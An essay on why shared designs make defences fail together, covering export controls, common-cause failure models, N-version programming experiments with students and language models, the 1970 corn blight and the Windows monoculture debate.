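# Monoculture and diversity in defences against dangerous technologies

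## What is a shared weakness, and whose is it?

Defences against dangerous technologies include laws, locks, export licences, suppliers' checks on their customers, and plans in case the rest fail. Many of them depend on something shared. Laboratories in different countries run the same security software, companies check their orders against the same list of restricted items, and a whole family of weapons may depend on a material that only a few factories make. Sharing saves money and lets defenders concentrate on one good design or one point of control, but a single flaw or workaround can then undo a great deal of protection at once. Reliability engineers, computer-security specialists and arms-control analysts have worked on parts of this problem, and their vocabularies only partly overlap.

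### Technologies with two uses

A dual-use technology has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. The Luxembourg government's guidance for exporters, *Definition of dual-use items* on Guichet.lu, gives examples such as computers of a certain capacity, natural virus strains such as Ebola, chemicals that industry buys in bulk, and machine tools. Banning these outright would hurt a country's own hospitals and factories, so governments usually impose checks and conditions instead.

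Those checks and conditions form part of a protective regime, which is the set of laws, technical barriers, suppliers' checks and response plans that together guard against one danger. A public swimming pool's fence, depth markings, lifeguard and emergency telephone make up a small one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied how regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get organisations to adopt security standards, and found four elements critical: leadership with institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement.

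The parts of a regime often come from different sources. The European Union has one common list of dual-use items, which the European Parliament traces to international arrangements including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and related goods), the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A common list means that the twenty-seven member governments do not each have to write their own. But if nobody thought to include an item, it is missing in every member state except those whose governments have added it to a national list.

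### How barriers fit together

The word monoculture comes from farming, and computer scientists have borrowed it for software. It means many defences, or many protected things, built to the same design, so that one flaw affects them all. Anyone who uses one password for email, bank and work accounts has created a monoculture, because a leak of that password exposes all three.

Redundancy means having more than one barrier for the same task, whether or not the barriers differ. A car's spare wheel is a familiar example. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says the alternatives can be "identical or diverse", as long as any one of them can do the job regardless of what has happened to the others.

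Identical spares work well against accidents that strike one part at a time, but badly against common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail at once for the same reason. For example, a power cut silences both of two mains-powered alarm clocks on the same bedside table. The causes that the IAEA lists include design and manufacturing faults, maintenance errors, natural events and failures that cascade from elsewhere in the plant. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, concluded from operating experience and risk analyses that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear power plants.

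Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that such failures are also rare, which makes them hard to study from the records of any one plant. Experts disagree on what to count. A *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety* found that these failures had occurred in virtually every complex system that relies on redundancy, but that the term "means different things to different people".

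The usual remedy is diversity, meaning differences between defences that make them fail in different circumstances. A household with a torch and candles has some diversity, whereas one with two brands of torch that take the same batteries has very little. The IAEA, however, includes different manufacturers and sizes of equipment among the attributes that can provide diversity, along with different working principles and design teams. It gives the example of a reactor that shuts down on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit, because a fault that disables the pressure sensor may not affect the temperature sensor. Electropedia's *diversity* (2014) defines the term more broadly, as any two or more different ways of achieving an objective, provided specifically as a defence against common-cause failure. A difference of brand is at most weak evidence of such diversity, because two manufacturers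 may buy the same chip or follow the same faulty standard.

The arrangement of the barriers matters as much as their number. Defence in depth means placing barriers one after another so that an attacker must pass them all, as with a bank's street door, guard and vault. The IAEA describes five levels for nuclear plants, from preventing abnormal operation to limiting the harm from a large release of radioactive material. The NRC's *Defense in depth* states the purpose as avoiding exclusive reliance on any single layer, "no matter how robust".

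Both agencies want the layers to be independent, but independence is the main difficulty. If three bank doors open with the same key, a thief who has that key can get through all of them. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (2016), by Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, traces the term's history for the NRC and finds that people have not always defined it consistently. A reader can therefore learn little from a claim to have defence in depth without knowing what the layers have in common.

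Alternative entry points are barriers side by side, and an attacker needs to get past only one of them. A house with a front door, a back door and a cellar window has three, and a better lock on the front door doesn't stop a burglar from using the window.

### Chokepoints and ways round them

A chokepoint is a material, machine, supplier or skill that an attacker needs on every known route to a dangerous capability, and that defenders can control. The only bridge to an island is a chokepoint for anyone with a car. A substitute route is another design, material or process that reaches the same capability without the controlled item, as a boat reaches the island without the bridge. A capable actor is an organisation or state with the money, staff and time to develop a substitute route.

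*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, describes four ways for the United States to manage trade in powerful dual-use technologies. Washington can try to keep a monopoly. It can supply the technology to its allies and deny it to its adversaries. It can join the other countries that have the technology in deciding what is safe to sell and to whom, which the paper calls "suppliers against seekers". Or it can seek cooperative management, in which trade and local development go ahead under terms that all the parties have accepted. The first three depend on buyers being unable to get the technology elsewhere, and give them no say in the terms.

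"Nowhere else to go" has two meanings that are easy to confuse: that no one else sells the item, or that the buyer cannot do without it. On the first, Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, reports that the US Congress has pressed for coordination with allies partly so that controlled goods are not widely available from alternative sources. But even perfect agreement among sellers does not stop a buyer from finding a way to do without the item. Dallas (2024) warns that the traditional measures, foreign availability and American market share, can make policymakers overconfident. He argues that American control over the software and equipment for making semiconductors looks strong but is effective only if the supply chain is linear and the final product is a necessary input to what China is trying to achieve, and neither condition always holds.

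### Two kinds of sharing

When people worry that a protective regime has "a single point of failure", they may mean either of two quite different things.

The defenders may share a weakness because they all use the same safeguard. Anyone who finds a way past it can then get past all of them, and the damage grows with the number of defenders who rely on it.

Attackers may instead share a dependence. If every known route to the weapon needs the same item, controlling that item stops all of them, and defenders have only one thing to watch. But if somebody finds a route that doesn't need the item, the control no longer stops anyone able to use that route.

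The two can exist in the same regime. In an invented case, ten laboratories each hold a stock of a hazardous material, and all ten use the same brand of electronic lock. Turning the material into a weapon requires a special valve that only one company in the world makes, and that company checks every customer.

Suppose a thief discovers that a certain magnet opens the lock. The thief can now reach all ten stocks, but still has no valve. The laboratories respond by fitting ten locks that each work differently. This is an improvement, because the next trick of this kind will probably open one laboratory instead of ten. The drawback is that a thief who needs only one stock now has ten mechanisms to search for a flaw.

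Meanwhile, a government with its own supply of the material assigns forty engineers to build a weapon that needs no valve, and after six years they succeed. The ten new locks don't hinder them, and a hundred wouldn't either, because the engineers never have to get past one. More variety among the defenders removes the shared weakness but leaves the shared dependence unchanged.

Adding suppliers would not have helped either. A second valve-maker protects honest customers against a fire at the first factory, but it also gives a dishonest customer a second sales office to deceive, and the engineers with the valveless design don't need a valve from either company. Different kinds of defence might have helped, such as monitoring the other parts that a valveless design would need, inspecting for the weapons programme itself, or preparing to limit the harm if a weapon appears.

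The valve company is a chokepoint for attackers, but all the defenders also rely on it to control exports, so one bribed clerk in its export department could defeat the control without attackers having to invent anything. The test for a suspected shared weakness is how many defences would fail if the flaw became known. The test for a suspected shared dependence is how many attackers would have to stop, and for how long, if the item vanished from the market.

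### Who is attacking

The answer to the second test depends on the attacker. Money is a rather poor way to sort attackers. In *Categorizing Threat*, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007), at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, left funding out of their eight-level scale because, they argued, the value of currency fluctuates and a sum of money is hard to translate into ability. Money can also be a disadvantage, because an organisation that buys expertise or access from outsiders becomes easier to detect. Their scale scores commitment and resources: what the attacker will risk, how well it keeps secrets, how long it can prepare, how many technical staff it has, what they know, and whether it can place somebody inside the target. Clem, Depoy and colleagues did include funding in another Sandia table, and cautioned that every level was only an approximation.

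Duggan and colleagues at Sandia drew up a scale of attackers, from one or a few people with days or weeks to prepare up to groups with hundreds of technical staff and years or decades. They rated an attacker's knowledge as high only if the attacker could maintain a research and development programme, and none of the four lower levels has a high rating in any field. On this view, attackers in the lower half of the scale cannot invent a way round a control and have to use one that someone else has found, so the division between the two halves is the important one for substitute routes. The scale is only informed judgement, based on literature surveys and case studies, but the division is useful.

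A rougher sorting into three classes is enough for most purposes:

| | Money | Technical staff | Time | Tolerance of exposure | Substitute routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Savings or wages | One or a few | Days to months | Usually low, since arrest ends the attempt | Follow one that others have published or sold |
| Organised groups | Crime, donations or business income | Tens, sometimes more | Months to years | Low for most criminals, very high for fanatics | Adapt one, often with outside help |
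| States | Public budgets | Hundreds or more | Years to decades | Varies with what the state has to lose | Can develop their own |

An individual attacker tends to take the easiest way in. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) notes that designers who expect only hackers or common criminals can therefore ignore large classes of flaws. A monoculture suits an individual attacker very well, because once somebody else finds and publishes a flaw, the attacker can use it everywhere. But a chokepoint may stop an individual completely until somebody offers a way round it.

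States and their intelligence services are the original example of what the committee called a high-grade threat, an adversary that organises an attack as an industrial enterprise. Such an attacker obtains a duplicate of the target system and practises on it where the owner cannot see. It looks for the most obscure flaw because that flaw is likely to remain unfixed the longest. If the defender uses ten different systems, the attacker has to buy ten duplicates, which adds expense and delay but is unlikely to stop the attack.

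*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) matches five levels of protection for AI developers' research secrets to five levels of attacker. It extends an earlier RAND framework, in which the top level of attacker is equivalent to roughly a thousand specialists who spend years, and up to $1 billion, on one operation. A budget of that size could also pay for a search for substitute routes. A chokepoint therefore seems more likely to delay a state than to stop it, though some items may have no substitute at any price.

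The defences differ accordingly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their two lowest levels largely extend ordinary good practice, while protection against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and travel restrictions. Some of these measures could also need government support and years of preparation.

Organised groups are the hardest to fit into any scheme. MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government on security, put "very sophisticated and capable" insurgent or terrorist groups in its top level alongside national militaries. Tolerance of exposure also does not rise steadily with size. A fanatical group may accept the deaths of its own members, while a government with trade to lose may drop a programme once others discover it. The boundaries also shift over time, and in 1991 the National Research Council's committee already expected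 cheaper computing to bring high-grade attacks from sources other than governments.

How much protection do several barriers give if they tend to fail together? When does variety among them do more good than harm, given that it also creates more ways in? How long can a control that relies on a chokepoint hold back a state with the resources to look for another design or material, and does it still stop everyone else? The records of nuclear, chemical, biological and computing controls bear on these questions. So does the proposal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in his work on a "vulnerable world", that humanity might need a single global regime to protect it.

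## How much do several barriers protect if they tend to fail together?

If two barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. This follows from the product rule, which multiplies the separate chances of failure to get the chance of a joint failure. A third independent barrier of the same quality would lower this to one in a thousand. Several mediocre barriers can therefore give excellent protection if their failures are independent.

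Statisticians call barriers independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails. Real barriers rarely meet this condition, and how far they fall short depends on why they fail together.

### Causes that strike every barrier at once

Reliability engineers often begin with the beta-factor model. It splits a barrier's failures into two groups. A fraction of them, β, comes from causes that disable every barrier of that kind at once, and the rest strike each barrier separately. If p is the chance that one barrier fails, the chance that two fail together is about

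βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two emergency generators each have a one in a hundred chance of not starting, and one failure in ten comes from something they share, such as a bad delivery of fuel. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. The product rule would have given 0.0001, so a shared cause behind a tenth of the failures makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely.

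Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from the term βp, which does not shrink when the operator buys more generators. A third generator would lower the figure only to about 0.0010, whereas halving β, perhaps by filling the tanks from two suppliers, would lower it to about 0.0006. But β is hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare.

The model is also rather crude, because it assumes that a shared cause either disables every barrier or does nothing. It doesn't explain where β comes from, and it can't describe two barriers that fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

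### Challenges that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation of how barriers can fail together even without bad fuel or any contact between them. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions side by side. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that some inputs are harder than others for every team.

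Let θ (theta) be the proportion of all the teams that might have written the program whose version would fail on a given input. Its average over all inputs, E[θ], is the chance that a single version fails. On any one input, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ², and a standard identity splits this into two parts:

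E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure that the product rule gives. Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failure more likely than the product rule gives, even if the teams worked completely separately.

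This argument also applies outside software. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on the same kind of model for hardware, in which a component's chance of failing varies with its operating conditions.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A depot screens parcels for contraband with an X-ray scanner. One contraband parcel in ten holds something the scanner detects poorly, such as thin sheets lying flat, and the scanner misses these parcels with probability 0.82. It misses the others with probability 0.02, so overall it misses 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10% of contraband parcels.

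If the manager adds a second scanner of the same type, with its own operator, the pair misses 6.8% of contraband rather than the 1% the manager expects. Both scanners miss a hard parcel with probability 0.82², or 0.6724, and an easy one with probability 0.0004. The second scanner stops 90% of contraband on its own but only about a third of what gets past the first, because a parcel that has got past the first is very probably a hard one. To reproduce this result, the beta-factor formula needs a β of about two-thirds, although the scanners have no fault, fuel or operator in common.

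### Methods that find different things hard

Suppose the manager buys a sniffer dog instead. The dog also misses 10% of contraband, but a different 10%, such as contraband in airtight tins.

| Contraband parcels | Share of all | Scanner misses | Dog misses | Two scanners both miss | Scanner and dog both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the scanner | 10% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.6724 | 0.0164 |
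| Hard for the dog | 10% | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.0004 | 0.0164 |
| Hard for neither | 80% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Average | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0676 | 0.0036 |

Only 0.36% of the contraband gets past both the scanner and the dog. This is about a nineteenth of what gets past two scanners, and less than the 1% that would get past the scanner and the dog if their failures were independent.

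Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, made this extension to Eckhardt and Lee's model. They allowed different versions to come from different methods of development, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then gives way to a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

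The covariance is positive if the challenges that are hard for method A are also hard for method B, and the pair then does worse than the product rule predicts. If one method tends to be strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than predicted. The covariance for the scanner and the dog is −0.0064.

The depot's gain depends on how many parcels are hard for both the scanner and the dog. If a tenth of the scanner's hard parcels were also hard for the dog, the pair would perform exactly as the product rule predicts. If half were, the pair would miss 3.6% of the contraband, ten times as much as with no overlap but about half as much as two scanners. So the manager needs to know which parcels each method misses, because the 10% miss rates aren't enough to work out the overlap.

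*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about AI models that write software and others that check it, proposes expressing this as the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that the product rule predicts. A ratio of 1 means that failures are independent. The ratio is 6.8 for the two scanners and 0.36 for the scanner and the dog.

### Barriers and votes

In the depot, either screener alone can stop a parcel, so contraband gets through only if both fail. Some software works similarly. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for the signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the results did not match.

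But many machines have no safe state, so engineers run three or more versions and follow the majority. Majority voting is much more vulnerable to shared difficulty than successive barriers are. Suppose the depot had three scanners of the same type and opened a parcel only if at least two raised the alarm. It would miss 9.3% of contraband, hardly better than the 10% for a single scanner, whereas three independent scanners would miss 2.8%. On the hard parcels, voting raises the miss rate from 82% to 91%, because each scanner is wrong more often than it is right. The experiments on N-version programming mostly concern majority votes, so applying their results to successive barriers requires some care.

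### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee had a theorem but hardly any data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson (1986) supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier project had exposed.

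Each student's program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the answers against another program that had been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case in 1,255 of the million cases, and in two of those, eight of the 27 programs failed. The statistics that Knight and Leveson report imply that there would have been about 126 cases of multiple failure if the programs had failed independently. The excess is far too large to be due to chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

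About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

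A shared education does not seem to explain this. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

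### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the result for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. This account of the criticisms relies on the passages Knight and Leveson chose to quote.

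The critics mainly complained that the students had not followed the method properly. Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Avizienis and Lyu also considered the problem too small, with a specification of six pages compared with 64 in their own experiment at UCLA. They said their teams had produced very few identical faults.

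Knight and Leveson had good answers to most of these criticisms. Their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in one of the earlier UCLA experiments, though that experiment's test cases may have been unusually hard. The 64-page specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Nobody at UCLA had published a statistical test of independence.

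The strongest reply to the critics came from a separate NASA experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs by a process close to the one the critics recommended, and Kelly, one of those critics, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, these programs did not fail independently either.

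The critics did have a point about realism, since all of these experiments used students and small programs, and nobody had shown how professionals would do on a large one. Knight and Leveson conceded this and said their conclusion applied only to the problem they had set.

They also never claimed that several versions are useless. The reply reports an average failure rate of about 40 per million for three of their programs voting by majority, against 700 per million for a single program. Based on the counts for the individual programs, the rate with voting would have been about one per million if failures were independent. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about seventeen, but a designer who assumed independence would still have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

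An error of that size matters most when the target failure rate is extremely low. For critical systems in airliners, American regulators in practice wanted no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation. A tester would have to run such a system for about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence. A claim that several barriers together fail once in a billion times therefore nearly always rests on assumptions.

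### Programs written by language models

The main practical obstacle to N-version programming was always the cost of having three teams write the same software. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made extra versions cheap, which has revived the old question of how much those versions protect if they tend to fail together.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used the same missile specification, 23 models from several companies, and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against 115 expected if the failures were independent.

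The AI systems had 429 joint failures, less than four times the number expected by chance, while the students had 1,255, ten times the number expected. The lower ratio does not show that AI systems are more diverse than students, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, raised the number expected by chance. Among the Rust programs alone, joint failures were about 85 times the expected number.

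A single geometry mistake was the main cause. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from rival companies' systems. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one, as they diagnose it, looks more like a tempting but incorrect shortcut.

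They then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, taking a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for the method. It is good evidence that voting removes mistakes made by only one program, since the one bad program accounts for more than half of the mean of 387. But voting did little against the mistake that several programs shared. The 5,452 groups that failed at all did so about 416 times each on average, almost exactly the number of cases on which programs in the same language failed together, so nearly all the remaining failures came from the shared fault.

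This experiment used only one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of instruction. They left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, and discarded programs that could not pass three basic tests.

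For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. For example, two programs that each fail three tests out of ten would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. The overlap was significantly larger than expected by chance in 65.9% of pairs, and in 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

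As Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison treats all tests within each category as equally hard. Some of the excess may therefore arise only because some tests are harder than others, rather than from any special likeness between the models. This makes no difference to the user of the programs, because uneven difficulty is what makes the product rule fail in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

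Voting again helped a little. A single program that had passed the basic tests fully solved its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three such programs and 91% for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that these votes captured 43% and 44% of the improvement that would have occurred if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share dropped to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Using several programming languages made a modest difference, and rewording the instructions made almost none.

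The choice of partner mattered a good deal. The pair of models whose failures overlapped least achieved 59% of the possible improvement in votes of three and 69% in votes of five, but no combination beat the best single model. After programs that failed the basic tests were excluded, those by GPT-OSS were fully correct 98% of the time on their own, compared with 97% for votes by the strongest pair of models. This is a sound reason not to add weaker voters to a good program, but it does not apply to defence in depth. If each barrier can stop an attack alone, adding a weak one cannot make the others worse, provided that nobody becomes less careful because of it.

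Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but most had made the same error of relying on general features of a grid, such as its dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Different symptoms are thus weak evidence of different causes, and a defender who knows only that two barriers have so far failed on different occasions should not be very reassured.

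The study used short, clearly worded contest problems and left out the largest available models, partly because of cost. Nogueira and colleagues argue that clear wording is the most favourable condition for independence, so real software should show less of it, which is plausible but untested. The stronger models in their sample had less in common with the others, which leaves open whether the overlap will shrink as models improve.

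Separate authorship has therefore been a poor guide to whether barriers will fail separately, both for work by students 3,000 miles apart and for the products of competing companies. Ghanem notes that a leading standard for checking software defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two firms can meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model, and he argues that they would then share its blind spots. His paper reports no new experiment, but he suggests a sensible remedy, which is to run both barriers on the same set of known problems and count how often they miss the same ones.

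Even that count would hold only for the mix of problems in the set, because every average in these models and experiments depends on how often each kind of challenge comes up. Here the challenges came from random number generators and test designers, and nobody was looking for inputs that would defeat a particular group of programs. The experiments therefore give a fair picture of accidental faults, but not of deliberate attacks. A mistake that surfaces in about 400 cases per million may be tolerable when it is triggered by accident, but an attacker who knew of it could send only the inputs that trigger it.

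## Does a common design make defences fragile in practice?

The experiments on separately written programs were small, and nobody depended on the results. Common designs have been tested on a far larger scale in farming, against a fungus, and in desktop computing, against hostile programmers.

### The corn crop of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two parent lines in the same field. One line must not pollinate itself, so the companies used to pay workers to pull off its tassels, which shed the pollen. In the early 1960s they began to avoid this expense by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produced no viable pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its mother. All the hybrids that came from these plants therefore had the same cytoplasm, however much they differed otherwise.

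Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85 to 90% of American corn contained it in 1970. Browning (1974), in *Diversity – The Only Assurance Against Genetic Vulnerability to Disease in Major Crops*, puts the area at about 58 million acres.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States before a new strain, race T, appeared. Race T was extremely virulent on plants with Texas cytoplasm. It damaged scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Between February and June 1970 it spread through the southeastern states. The wind carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

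Forecasters had expected a crop of 4.8 billion bushels. According to Bauer, the blight and a drought in some areas together reduced it by about 700 million, or 15%, and the blight's share is hard to estimate. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts the loss from the epidemic at about 16%, worth some $8 billion today. Shike's *When the Corn Died* gives 25% for the whole country, which looks too high. The Illinois secretary of agriculture gave the same figure for his state, one of the worst affected. The northern and western parts of the Corn Belt had a normal or good year, which made up for some of the damage further south (*mapping the 1970 corn blight*, agro.biodiver.se, 2012).

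So a weakness in nearly nine-tenths of the crop cost roughly a seventh of the harvest. The shared trait set the maximum loss, but the actual loss also depended on the weather, since this fungus needs warmth and damp. In 1971, much of the crop still had Texas cytoplasm, and the fungus had survived the winter and appeared earlier than in 1970, yet farmers harvested the highest yields on record. They had planted somewhat more resistant seed than expected, but Bauer attributes the yields mostly to a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August. A monoculture can therefore be fragile even if it goes years without a disaster.

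The recovery was quick. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, says researchers had identified the cause and a potential solution by late summer 1970. Seed companies went back to using normal cytoplasm and removing tassels. Two years later, the average yield was 10% higher than ever before.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky see the blight as an unusually unlucky result of a sensible improvement, rather than the catastrophic mistake by breeders that textbooks describe. Breeders didn't know of the susceptibility when they adopted the cytoplasm, but Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new strain to 1961, in the Philippines. Even if the mutation was bad luck, the companies had chosen to put one cytoplasm into nearly all their seed, which determined how much damage a single mutation could do.

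A committee of the National Academy of Sciences took this second view in its 1972 study, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) recounts that the committee warned about trends in modern breeding and recommended broadening the genetic base of the major crops. The committee's figures for 1969 showed that six breeding lines were used in the hybrids on at least 71% of the corn land, and that nine varieties covered half of the wheat land. Browning quotes the committee's remark that it was "possibly not accidental" that all the serious, widespread corn epidemics had occurred since 1960. This is suggestive at best, because there were outbreaks in only three years.

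The National Research Council's later report points out, however, that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable, nor does variety alone protect it. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a fungus virtually destroyed them because they shared a susceptibility to it. The report calls such cases unusual, but the corn blight also spread through many varieties, so a cautious farmer who bought different hybrids from several companies could easily have lost them all.

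Replacing one common design with another may only delay the next failure. Browning describes how a family of oats that resisted the diseases common at the time spread to 98% of Iowa's oat acreage in the 1940s. A new blight then struck it, and farmers switched to another family, which made up 95% of the acreage by 1948. That family resisted the blight, but new races of rust, a different fungal disease, soon overcame it.

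Browning and his colleagues then tried mixtures. In their trials, susceptible oats had much less rust when grown among resistant plants than when grown alone. Mixtures later did well on more than half a million acres a year in Iowa and in a trial in Texas, where the disease season is longer and more severe. This is good evidence that variety can slow an epidemic and protect even susceptible plants. The evidence applies to dangers that spread from one victim to the next.

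### The case against Windows

Computer worms, which copy themselves from one machine to another without the owner's help, also spread this way. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) used the comparison with farming to argue that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to national security. The trade association that published the paper had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, but said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

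They started from society's dependence on networked computers for power, food distribution, air traffic control and banking. They noted that Windows accounted for 94% of consumer operating system sales in the United States in 2002, so an attack that worked on one computer would work on nearly all of them. A worm could spread with little need to adapt to different machines. Spare computers would have the same flaw and would not help, which left diversity as the main protection.

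Geer and colleagues did not expect patches, or corrections to software already in use, to solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 by the middle of September, roughly one every six days. Many users didn't know how to install them, and the operators of critical systems hesitated because a patch could cause faults. The Slammer worm struck in 2003 even though a patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months.

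The report's weakest claim is that Windows probably had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. Nobody had counted the flaws, and the figure comes from squaring the ratio of Windows' code size to theirs. But the main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even an excellent system would expose all its users to whatever flaws remained.

As a remedy, they proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer its Office programs on rival systems, so that customers could switch systems.

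### What the critics said

The first objection was that Windows computers differ from one another more than cloned potatoes do. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange between Geer and Dave Aucsmith, Aucsmith replied that computers already varied in their defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software. Security specialist Marcus Ranum also pointed to differences between installations.

Aucsmith's larger complaint was about cost. Companies standardise because one system is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and every additional system may need its own version of the company's custom software. He observed that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault grounding one type. This fairly describes how businesses behave, but it does not fully answer Geer, because an airline bears much of the cost if its fleet is grounded, whereas much of the harm from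 an infected computer falls on people other than its owner.

Variety also gives defenders more to repair. Suppose everyone uses one system with 100 undiscovered flaws, and half the users then move to a rival that also has 100, ten of which it shares with the first. There are now 190 flaws to find and fix. Each computer still has 100, so it is as exposed as before. But the number of flaws that could affect every computer has fallen from 100 to ten.

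Whether this is worth the trouble depends on what the computers do. If half of a city's emergency call centres fail, the other half can take their calls, so two partial failures are much better than one total failure. If a company stores a secret on all its machines, a break-in to either half may be just as bad as a break-in to both.

An intelligent attacker can also prepare for both systems. *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (Cowan, 2003) estimated that attacking two different systems takes about twice the effort of attacking one, and that running two costs the defender about twice as much. Geer and colleagues themselves described Nimda, a worm that could spread through any of five separate flaws. A similar worm could exploit one flaw in Windows and another in a rival system.

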